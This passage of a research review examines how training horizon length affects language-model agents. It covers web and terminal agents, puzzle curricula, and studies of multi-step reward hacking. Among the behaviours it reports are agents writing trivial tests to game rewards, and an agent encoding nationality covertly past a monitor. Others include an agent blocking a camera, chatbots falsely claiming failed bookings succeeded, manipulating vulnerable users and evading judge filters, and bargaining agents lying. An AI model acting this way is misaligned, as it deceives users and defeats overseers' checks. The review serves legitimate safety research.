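A fair comparison needs more than two horizons because the effect may rise and then fall. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's rollouts, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. With these cut-offs, the model solved 24, 25, 29 and 26 terminal tasks, respectively, at least once in eight attempts. Comparing only 8,000 and 16,000 tokens would have shown almost no effect. The longer cut-offs also gave the model more text to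 train on, and training time rose from 10 to 51 hours, so this design doesn't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of more training.

The best value can also depend on the tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained agents with GRPO and a fixed limit of 50 steps. This long limit helped on AppWorld but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of tool use. An experiment on one set of tasks therefore can't establish a general rule about horizons.

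Every agent in the comparison needs the same step limit at test time, even if the agents trained with different limits. *IterResearch* (2025) trained an agent with a limit of 32 rounds. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the agent scored 15.2% with 32 rounds at test time and 42.5% with 2,048. If each agent kept its training limit during the test, the experimenter could credit the training for a higher score that came from extra steps. Testing every agent at both a short and a long limit would show whether an agent's advantage depends on having more steps.

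The margins of error in Dang and colleagues' results come from evaluating the models four times, so they don't measure variation between training runs, which requires repeating the training. If the share of flattery varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, five runs per arm give a standard error of about three points on the difference between two arms. That is precise enough to distinguish 46% from 7%, but not to reliably detect a difference of four points.

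After every round, the experimenter should run each model on the held-out tasks and record its pass rate under every arm's score, the length of its rollouts and how often it uses each strategy. Someone who doesn't know which arm produced a conversation should label it as flattering or candid. The experimenter should also record how many examples and tokens each arm trained on. Measuring every round shows whether the long arm has levelled off or is still learning slowly.

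A fair comparison needs to count each strategy's share separately for each task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that idealised reward training does not change the odds between two equally rewarded answers to the same prompt, but the share across all prompts can still change. In the paper's environment, this effect alone raised the combined share of reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points.

Suppose 90% of rollouts pass on easy bookings, and 10% of those passing rollouts use the unpaid hold. On an equal number of hard bookings, 10% pass, and 60% of those use the hold. The hold then accounts for 15% of all passing rollouts. If training raises both pass rates to 100% but doesn't change the share of passing rollouts that use the hold on either kind of booking, the combined figure rises to 35%. A longer step limit that helped mainly with hard bookings could raise the combined figure in the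 same way, making it look as though the longer horizon had taught the agent to cheat.

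## What a longer horizon does to an agent's competence

Training on longer attempts can teach an agent skills that short attempts never require, such as recovering from a failed command. It also changes the agent's habits, including how often it checks its work, how long it keeps trying and when it stops. Both kinds of change can raise or lower the pass rate, so it can't show on its own which has happened.

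### Web agents with short and long step limits

The most direct evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who used expert iteration, which they call online filtered behaviour cloning. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a discussion forum and a content management system. They used 750 tasks for training and 62 for testing. The agent could click, type, scroll, go back, use a search engine, or stop and give an answer. They trained three versions, one each with a limit of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and allowed each up to 30 steps at test time, although most tasks need only about six.

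The five-step agent improved quickly, then got worse as training continued. At test time it often stopped too early, even though it had many more steps available. The training limit could easily cause this, since every example the agent learned from ended within five steps. A short limit also yields fewer training examples, which probably added to the overfitting.

The 20-step agent learned slowly. Shen and colleagues read its rollouts and found that early in training it favoured going back and trying random links, as if these actions led to success. A filter that judges whole rollouts makes this mistake likely. Suppose half the successful rollouts take five direct steps, and the other half take the same five steps plus 15 of wandering. Wandering makes up 15 of every 25 training actions, although it contributed nothing. After several more rounds, the agents with longer limits began to recover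 and became more robust. They did better than the five-step agent on the content management system, where tasks require exploration, but about the same on the forum.

Extra steps helped even without training. When the agent declared a task finished, Shen and colleagues prompted it to think again, which raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Making it reason for longer before each action raised the rate to only about 26%. Opening another page can give the agent new information that it can't get by reasoning longer about what it has already seen. But repeated prompting led the agent to abandon some correct answers.

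### Raising the limit during training

Shen and colleagues then tried starting with a short limit and raising it. They compared two schedules for the limit $h_i$ in round $i$:

$$h_i=\min(10+i,\,30)\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i=\min(10\,i,\,30)$$

The second, faster schedule reaches 30 steps in the third round, while the first has reached only 20 by the tenth. After ten rounds on WebArena, the faster schedule scored 32.25% and the slower one 29.50%. The fixed 20-step limit used more training steps than the faster schedule and scored nearly three points less. With 62 test tasks, each gap amounts to less than two tasks, so Shen and colleagues' larger runs are more informative.

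The researchers generated 128,000 training tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 13 real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. Each update used 512 successful rollouts, which should limit the effect of differences in yield.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

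On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps left the agent more than ten points worse than no training. Its rollouts grew much longer early in training, and it began to explore aimlessly. The agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With the rising limit, the agent's rollouts got shorter and then longer, and it went back and searched more often once the limit had reached 30. It also wrote less reasoning before each action, so it seems to have replaced some of its reasoning with exploration.

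The rising limit's advantage over a fixed limit of 10 is less certain. The gap is 5.7 points on WebVoyager's 427 tasks, a little under two standard errors, and 2.3 points on WebArena's 812 tasks, about one standard error. A model judge filtered the training rollouts, and it agreed with WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time, so some failed rollouts probably entered the training data.

Results on individual websites varied much more. On a recipe site, the agent trained with the rising limit solved 57.1% of tasks, while both the 10-step agent and the untrained one solved 25.7%. But it solved fewer tasks than the 10-step agent on GitHub (45.2% against 70.9%) and Amazon (48.3% against 74.1%). Each site has only about 33 tasks, but these gaps still amount to eight or more tasks. Leaving the site to search the web helped the agent find recipes, but it sometimes did the same on sites like GitHub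 and Amazon, where the site's own filters would have worked better.

*KLong* (2026) uses a similar schedule, training an agent for very long tasks by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. *LexiHorizon* (2026) shows that an agent can get worse if the limit stays too low. Its developers trained a search agent with a context limit of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The smaller limit kept cutting off rollouts before they finished, and the agent then began to write less, use its tools less and give fewer valid answers. The larger limit avoided this decline.

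### When the task itself needs more steps

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, varied how many actions a task requires, rather than the step limit, which sets how many an agent may take. They built tasks with the same decision rules and kind of reasoning, so that only the number of actions needed for success differed. In Sudoku, for example, a puzzle with more empty cells requires more actions. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, and a web navigation task.

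In one study, lengthening the horizon was enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's short index entry on the study, *horizon length*. WisPaper's longer summary, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), describes agents that improved steadily when trained on short puzzles but suddenly collapsed when trained on longer ones.

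Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of finding successes and to credit assignment. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* identifies similar problems, and describes the credit assignment problem as penalising correct early actions when a rollout later fails. Expert iteration avoids that penalty but still suffers from the shortage of successes, so long tasks will probably slow it down but may not cause the same sudden collapse.

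*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies that shorten the horizon. The agent can bundle several moves into one action, or the task can be divided into subgoals. In Sudoku, a subgoal might be completing one three-by-three box, with its own reward. Both remedies made training more stable and improved performance. According to WisPaper, bundling worked best when the agent could choose how many moves to combine.

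Bundling cells into one action raises the completion rate only if the agent makes fewer mistakes per cell. An agent that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time will complete a 30-cell puzzle in about 21% of attempts, whether it enters the cells one at a time or three at a time. Bundling could reduce mistakes because the agent has fewer observations and responses in which to make them, or because training works better when it has to assign credit to ten actions instead of 30.

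### When short tasks prepare an agent for long ones

Kim and colleagues also found that agents trained with shortened horizons did better on longer versions of the same tasks. According to WisPaper, agents trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. High accuracy on each cell would explain this. If accuracy per cell stays the same, an agent that solves 90% of 25-cell puzzles should solve about 83% of 45-cell ones, while an agent that solves 50% should solve only about 29%. However, the agents struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't seen in training.

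Short training tasks don't always prepare an agent so well for longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-1.7B that learned four-step tasks perfectly in five training runs, but succeeded on only 25% of eight-step tasks and on none with 16 steps. On eight-step tasks, the agent chose the right action after step four only 68.8% of the time, even when the experimenters supplied a correct history. If it always got the first four steps right, and its later errors were independent, it would complete about 22% of these tasks, close to the actual 25%. Most failures therefore seem to come from later steps that the agent had never learned to do, rather than from an accumulation of earlier mistakes.

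The chains of math problems in *h1* show a similar gap. After training only on single problems, the model solved 39.42% of two-problem chains. It would have solved 69.28% if its errors on the two problems had been independent. Using the result of one problem in the next seems to require a skill that single problems don't teach. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%, which more than doubled the successes available for the next stage of training.

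Practice on short Sudoku puzzles carries over to longer ones because filling the fortieth cell is much like filling the fourth. But the end of a travel booking is different from the beginning, so an agent that has only practised searching for flights may not be able to handle a rejected card at the payment page.

### Persistence in terminal agents

Dang and colleagues' terminal agents show what happens when training examples leave out the later stages of a rollout. The 4K student trained on only about the first 4,000 tokens of each recorded rollout, and the 16K student on up to about 16,000. Both students imitated a stronger model's recordings without any reward, so the experiment does not vary the step limit or the timing of feedback. But truncating the recordings does remove late actions from the training data, as a short step limit would.

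They tested each student eight times on every task. The 4K student succeeded in 78 attempts, the 8K student in 97, the 12K student in 111 and the 16K student in 110. The last two totals are almost equal, but results on individual tasks changed more. Of the 34 tasks that at least one student solved, the 16K student did better than the 12K student on 11 and worse on 13.

The table gives the number of successes out of eight on four tasks, with the average number of turns per attempt in brackets.

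| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive password | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Web scraper | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Vim text editor | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

At short horizons, Dang and colleagues describe *under-persistence*, the tendency to give up after an error. On the web scraper task, the 4K student never recovered after encountering the bug. It treated the faulty output as acceptable, corrected the report instead of the data behind it, or spent the rest of its attempt on an unrelated error. The 16K student succeeded five times, and in four of those it ran into the error and then repaired it.

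The Fortran task is good evidence that the 16K student had also become more skilled. The build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so every success requires recovering from a failure. The 16K student succeeded seven times, compared with three for the 8K student, and took fewer turns. It must have made better repairs, because trying for longer would have used more turns.

At long horizons, they describe *over-persistence*, in which the agent keeps working when it should stop. In failed attempts at the web scraper task, the 16K student often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and broke the script while trying to fix the fault. Its successful attempts across all tasks averaged 12.7 turns, compared with 10.8 for the 12K student.

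The evidence for over-persistence is weaker than the evidence for under-persistence. Dang and colleagues say that differences of one or two successes on a task are within sampling noise, so the fall on the Vim task from five successes at 8K to three at 16K could be noise. The 16K student also did better than the 12K student on both the Vim and web scraper tasks. On Vim, the 4K student took the most turns, which doesn't fit a simple progression from giving up too soon to carrying on too long. The average length of successful attempts can also rise because an agent has learned to solve tasks that need more turns. The 16K student had successes of at least 20 turns on 12 tasks, compared with six tasks for the 8K student.

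Comparing models on a single task avoids this problem. Two versions of the 16K student solved a software-version task in all eight attempts, but one averaged 17.5 turns and the other 9.9. The slower version had trained on all the data at 16K from the start. The faster one had first trained on all the rollouts up to 8K, then continued to 16K on the half of the longer rollouts that were most predictable to the 8K model. Since both versions succeeded every time, the difference in length seems to come from habit.

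Training on short rollouts before long ones also raised the total number of successes, from 110 to 123 when the second stage used every eligible long rollout and to 126 when it used only the most predictable 75% of them. Most of the gain therefore came from the two-stage schedule, and little from the selection. The gain resembles the one from Shen and colleagues' rising step limit, although the two-stage student also had extra training on long rollouts.

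### When distant goals weaken a nearby skill

Training on distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, studied this in simulated robots that receive a goal and learn from recorded movements. For each recorded action, training takes a later state in the same recording as the goal. As these goals moved further into the future, policies trained by behaviour cloning became much worse at reaching nearby goals, even when a perfect planner supplied those goals one at a time. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected. The explanation is that a distant goal gives less information about the next action. A robot can move three blocks into their final positions in six different orders, so the final arrangement doesn't reveal which block to pick up first. If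 $S$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $G_k$ the state $k$ steps later, the information that the goal adds about the action cannot increase with distance:

$$I(A;G_{k'}\mid S)\le I(A;G_k\mid S)\qquad\text{for } k'>k$$

The policy then learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal, though some mixtures of near and distant goals still worked well. This result is a reason to keep short tasks in the training set, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test language models, so it doesn't show that a language agent would start to ignore its instructions.

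### Telling skill from habit

Selection can change how often an agent uses a skill without weakening the skill. Suppose the booking agent reads the baggage rules in 20% of its rollouts. With a 30-step limit, it passes 80% of the time when it reads them and 60% when it doesn't. With a ten-step limit, only a quarter of the rollouts in which it reads the rules finish in time, so their pass rate falls to 20%, while rollouts that skip them still pass 60% of the time. By the strategy-share rule, after three rounds the agent reads the rules in 37% of rollouts under the long limit and 0.9% under the short one. The short-limit agent might still interpret the rules correctly if given them.

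Such a habit can be slow to return. If the developer then raised the limit to 30 steps, the agent would need about 12 more rounds before it read the rules in 20% of its rollouts again. This may be why Shen and colleagues' faster schedule did better than the slower one. They suggest that early experience with longer limits kept the agent from settling into always taking the shortest path.

An experimenter can separate the two kinds of change by controlling one of them. To test skill at a single step, whatever the agent's habits, the experimenter can supply a correct history and ask only for the next action. To test whether an agent stops too soon, the experimenter can prompt it to continue, as Shen and colleagues did with their untrained model. If the five-step agent then solved many more tasks, it would already have had the skill but stopped too early. To compare habits after an error, the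 experimenter can place both agents in the same broken state and count how often each investigates, retries or gives up.

Checking, retrying and stopping need to be counted separately because training can change one without the others. Shen and colleagues' agent learned to go back and search again, but in one task it submitted a software project from 2021 after writing that the task required one from 2022. Dang and colleagues' 16K student sometimes checked its output superficially and stopped while faults remained, but in other attempts it kept correcting trivial faults.

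Training probably reinforces retrying more strongly than checking. An agent that gives up after a visible error will almost certainly fail, so nearly all the successes after such errors come from rollouts in which it tried again. Checking helps only when the agent finds and repairs a hidden error. Suppose 20% of finished bookings contain one, and an agent that checks repairs half of them. Checking then raises the pass rate from 80% to 90%, so each round of training increases the odds that the agent checks by only 12.5%. An agent that checks 10% of its bookings at the start will check about 14% after three rounds. If the filter can't detect the hidden errors, checking doesn't improve the pass rate, and training won't reinforce it however many steps the agent has.

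## When reward over many steps teaches exploitation

In some exploits, the agent first takes a step that earns no extra reward but makes a later reward easier to get. Training reinforces that step only if it credits the step with the later reward.

### How a later reward strengthens an earlier step

Suppose the booking agent starts each task by turning the traveller's request into a checklist, and a program later tests the booking against that checklist. An overseer checks that every item on the list is correct, but not that the list is complete. The agent writes a full list in 80% of rollouts and a short one that omits the baggage and the return date in the other 20%. Both lists get full marks at the first step, but 90% of bookings pass after a short list and only 50% after a full one.

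If expert iteration filters whole rollouts by the final test, each round multiplies the odds that the agent writes a short list by 1.8, and the share of rollouts with short lists rises from 20% to 59% after three rounds. If it filters each step by that step's own score, it keeps short lists exactly as often as full ones, so their share stays at 20% on average.

Now suppose the overseer spots and rejects a quarter of the short lists. Filtering step by step multiplies their odds by 0.75 each round, so their share falls to 9.5% after three rounds. Filtering whole rollouts, which requires both an accepted list and a passing booking, multiplies their odds by 0.75 × 1.8, or 1.35, so their share rises to 38% in the same number of rounds. The overseer rejects the same fraction of short lists in both cases, but in the second the later reward outweighs the rejections.

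The same division applies in reinforcement learning, where one-step training ignores all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues use the term *multi-step reward hacking* only for undesired strategies that achieve a high score by combining two or more steps, each of which is necessary and none of which is enough alone. Shortening the optimisation horizon does not prevent a single undesired action that scores well by itself.

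### Approval in place of later reward

An agent trained only on immediate reward has no reason to read the baggage rules, because reading them earns nothing at the time. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses this by adding an overseer's approval $r^A$ to the immediate reward $r^I$ and training each action $a_i$, taken in state $s_i$, on their sum alone:

$$r_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s_i,a_i)=r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

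Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. The agent can learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to help. Farquhar and colleagues show with a causal diagram that this training gives the agent no incentive to use its current action to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of that action.

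They tested the idea in two language-model tasks and one small simulated world, varying only the optimisation horizon. The language tasks had just two steps, so their long horizon was two steps and their short horizon was one.

### Three environments and a fourth that failed

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the code earned a reward based on the share of those tests it passed. Ordinary policy-gradient training taught the agent to write correct tests that were too simple, which made the reward for passing them easy to earn. Its measured reward was higher than with one-step training, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The result held over ten training runs of each kind. Agents tried the exploit under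 both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored.

The second task was to judge loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The agent wrote a summary, which a monitor penalised for any mention of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. The agent trained with one-step training reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and the agent trained the ordinary way scored higher. Both set off the monitor at negligible rates. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the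 ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the one-step agent's did not. In one example, the ordinary agent described identical finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still passed the information on covertly, and the researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that reward at the second step can teach an agent to pass on forbidden information in the first, but it is weaker evidence that training against the monitor taught the agent to hide its reasoning.

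The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by first blocking the camera's view. The researchers calculated the best policy with value iteration, an exact method for small problems, and tried a range of optimisation horizons. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

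That middle setting may be hard to find in practice. The researchers could see when the agent blocked the camera, but a developer facing an exploit they can't detect wouldn't know when the horizon had become too long. The relationship between horizon length and performance isn't always orderly either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A short-horizon agent can also stumble into a long exploit if the first step happens to bring immediate reward.

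The researchers also built an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected training over the whole series to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes coordinated and earned more reward when they did, but they always went back to competitive bidding, as they did when trained on one auction at a time. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had two agents learning at once and much longer episodes. Crediting early actions with later reward makes a multi-step exploit learnable in principle, but an agent may still fail to learn it.

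### What approval costs

An agent trained on approval will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on outcomes, by an amount that depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, training would lead to the optimal policy. They also prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. This guarantee makes the method stronger than imitation, but it covers only one step of improvement on the expert.

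The main objection is that approval confines the agent to plans the overseer can judge. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably have rejected it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this but argue that the tradeoff is often worthwhile. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But if the reward might be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer can't tell which. They add that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so approval still allows plans that the overseer couldn't have produced. An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, since feedback during training can be slow.

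However, better forecasters could also lead the overseer to approve an exploit. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They think MONA is useful when even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable. This seems fair, but two-step tasks can't show how much performance the method would sacrifice on long tasks.

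Approval also has to be based on a prediction of later results rather than the results themselves. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The exploit returned, because the agent learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality. Expert iteration would have the same problem if it replayed steps from a saved state and filtered them by the results, because each step would again be credited with later reward. The finding also complicates the case for showing raters the outcome before they score an answer, although doing so can make an agent more honest in other settings.

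### Training on the approval of simulated users

Reward from users can also be exploited. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users played by other language models. They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | Agent's turns | What the agent learned to do |
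|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Encourage harmful behaviour that the user already wanted |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The simulated user rated every reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score for each conversation. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, and trained the model on both with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. Every reply took the label of its whole conversation, so a high rating for the second reply could reinforce the first.

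The model was almost entirely well behaved at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it. But only the setting about risky actions clearly depended on reward from a later turn. In that setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and tended to rate the agent's later messages more highly, so persuading them tended to raise the agent's rating one turn later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the user couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error, so a false confirmation could get a high rating immediately. The other two settings had only one turn.

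The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about exploitable feedback, and much of the harm occurred without a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant rise in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and they suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon. They may be right, but we can't tell from these runs whether the method was too weak or the longer horizon had no effect.

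### How the agent singled out vulnerable users

Most real people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so in the therapy-style setting Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users do so. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

The formula for a perfect round of expert iteration helps explain why making easily led users rare does so little to prevent harmful replies to them. The formula compares actions within the same situation, so if the agent can tell from a description that a user is easily led, the odds of a harmful reply to that user depend on how such users rate it. Disapproval from the other 98% of users affects only the replies those users get. Having fewer easily led users gives the agent fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't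 reverse the direction of learning.

A longer conversation did help the agent identify vulnerable users. When the researchers removed the description and made these users hard to recognise from their first message, the agent struggled to tell them apart from other users in one turn but did so easily in two. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and only their later replies could reveal which kind they were. The trained agent then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. The extra turn let the agent find out which kind of user it was talking to before deciding how to act, so this effect comes from the longer episode as well as the later reward.

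### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy-style agent remained almost as harmful. But it scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which had barely detected the problem even before the safety examples were added. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

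Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but of the several versions of its instructions tested, none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. Stricter filtering removed the obvious exploit, so the subtler one had less competition, much as the strategy-share rule would predict.

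In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, so the filter left only borderline examples. Training on those was still enough to make the agent clearly harmful.

In their early experiments, Williams and colleagues used a form of expert iteration that fine-tuned the latest model on the highest-rated conversations. It gave similar results to KTO, but they switched to KTO because it converged faster and more reliably. This is evidence that training only on successes can teach the same kind of manipulation. However, they describe the comparison only briefly, and it doesn't show how horizon length affects either method.

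### Bargaining agents in 2026

Money is a less artificial reward than a simulated user's rating. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap groceries. The buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message in every round, and during training they had four rounds to reach a deal. The reward was the trained agent's share of the *surplus*, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. An early message could therefore be rewarded for a deal struck several rounds later.

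When the researchers trained only the buyer, it moved the final price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. When they trained only the seller, the price moved in the seller's favour by 35% with GRPO and by 47% with CISPO, a related policy-gradient method. After CISPO training, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money.

A separate model rated each agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, its rating as a seller also fell, by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. Its rating as a buyer did not fall with GRPO and fell by only 0.12 with CISPO. These figures come from games in which neither side knew the other's limit.

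Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that deception emerged from maximising profit, but some of their other findings make the link less clear. Among untrained models, the better-informed side misled the other and still got the worse deal. In an example from the self-play runs, the trained model's messages stayed about as bland as before while its prices became much more aggressive. The judge saw the prices and both agents' true limits along with the messages, so part of the measured fall in honesty may reflect harder bargaining. The experiments also used one small model with its reasoning switched off, and never limited the reward to a single round. They show that training for profit made the agents less honest by this measure, but not that the delay before the reward contributed.

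### Selling against the customer's interest: a null result

An August 2026 experiment, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, found no clear effect of this kind. It gave customer-service agents a private incentive to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to check whether it knew what the customer was owed. They counted a false claim as deception only if the model had answered correctly, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation.

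Llama-3.1-8B deceived customers in 51% of these conversations before training. The researchers then used three methods to reward it for ending conversations with the company's preferred outcome. They used best-of-N fine-tuning, which samples several rollouts and trains on the best, much like a single round of expert iteration; DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse rollouts; and GRPO. Afterwards, the model deceived customers in 52%, 50% and 53% of conversations, respectively, all changes well within the margin of error. Only fine-tuning towards the outcome the customer was owed clearly changed the rate, lowering it to 40%.

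This is not good evidence that outcome rewards are safe. Only 10% of the original rollouts reached the company's preferred outcome, compared with 49% for the outcome the customer was owed, so the training in the company's favour had far fewer successes to learn from. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and not the model's own weights. They ran each method with two random seeds, didn't tune the settings, and stopped GRPO after 50 steps. For fine-tuning, the margin of error extends from a fall of eight points to a rise of nine, so they could have missed a moderate increase.

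In a second set of runs, a judge labelled each rollout as deceptive or not, and the researchers trained directly on the deceptive ones. Fully effective training would have made the model deceive almost every time. Instead, the measured rate rose from 47% to 52% with fine-tuning and to 55% with DPO, and neither rise was distinguishable from noise. Since directly rewarding deception changed so little, the training was probably too weak to show what an outcome reward would do. The customers may also have limited the benefit of lying, since they could look up the policy and caught about two-thirds of the lies.

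In the second set of runs, the share of lies that succeeded did rise, from 41% to about 77% in conversations with no incentive to deceive. The same thing happened when the researchers trained on the honest rollouts, so the direction of the reward can't be the cause.

Three differences might each explain why Williams and colleagues' model changed so much and the customer-service agent changed so little. Williams and colleagues trained until the reward stopped rising, started from a model that rarely misbehaved, and used simulated users who couldn't see the failed booking. The customer-service agent had much less training, already deceived half the time, and faced customers who could check its claims.

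### Testing the mechanism with expert iteration

No study described here uses expert iteration and varies only the horizon while measuring deception, manipulation or resource-seeking. Farquhar and colleagues' two-step tasks come closest, and an experimenter could adapt them for such a study fairly easily.

In the checklist example, both arms would start from the same 1,000 rollouts. The first arm would keep the 580 whole rollouts in which the booking passed. The second would keep all 1,000 lists, since every item on them is correct, and separately the 580 bookings that passed. Randomly discarding 420 lists would give both arms the same number of examples. When the second arm trains on a booking, the list must stay in the model's context but be excluded from the loss. Otherwise training would reinforce the list because the booking succeeded, and the two arms would be nearly the same.

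The experimenter would also need to check each booking against the traveller's full request, without training either arm on the results. In the whole-rollout arm, the pass rate should rise from 58% to 74% over three rounds only because short lists become more common. If 30% of bookings made from a short list met the full request, compared with 50% of those made from a full list, the share of travellers who got what they asked for would fall from 46% to 38% over the same rounds.

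Adding ordinary steps between the list and the booking would test whether the exploit spreads as fast when the two are further apart, which the two-step tasks couldn't. In theory it should, because a filter on whole rollouts gives the first of 50 steps as much credit as the first of two. But with a limited number of successful rollouts, the effects of the other 48 steps might hide the advantage of a short list.

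## When later feedback makes an agent more honest

Later feedback can also take away a reason to deceive, because a rater who has seen the outcome can compare it with what the agent promised.

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) is built on this idea. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on the same kind of conversation in every experimental condition and changed only what the rater knew when giving feedback. They lengthened the feedback horizon without changing the episode horizon.

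### Rating a shop assistant before and after the purchase

In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, though a feature is sometimes listed as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. Two other tasks, about restaurants and online courses, have the same structure.

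Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as the chatbot and used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the customer. The customer compared conversations with two shops and picked the service it preferred. In the immediate arm, it picked before learning how its purchase had turned out. In the *partial hindsight* arm, it first learned a limited amount about the outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had 8K resolution. In the *oracle hindsight* arm, it first learned the full outcome. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training with PPO or DPO.

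The researchers also measured the purchase's utility to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

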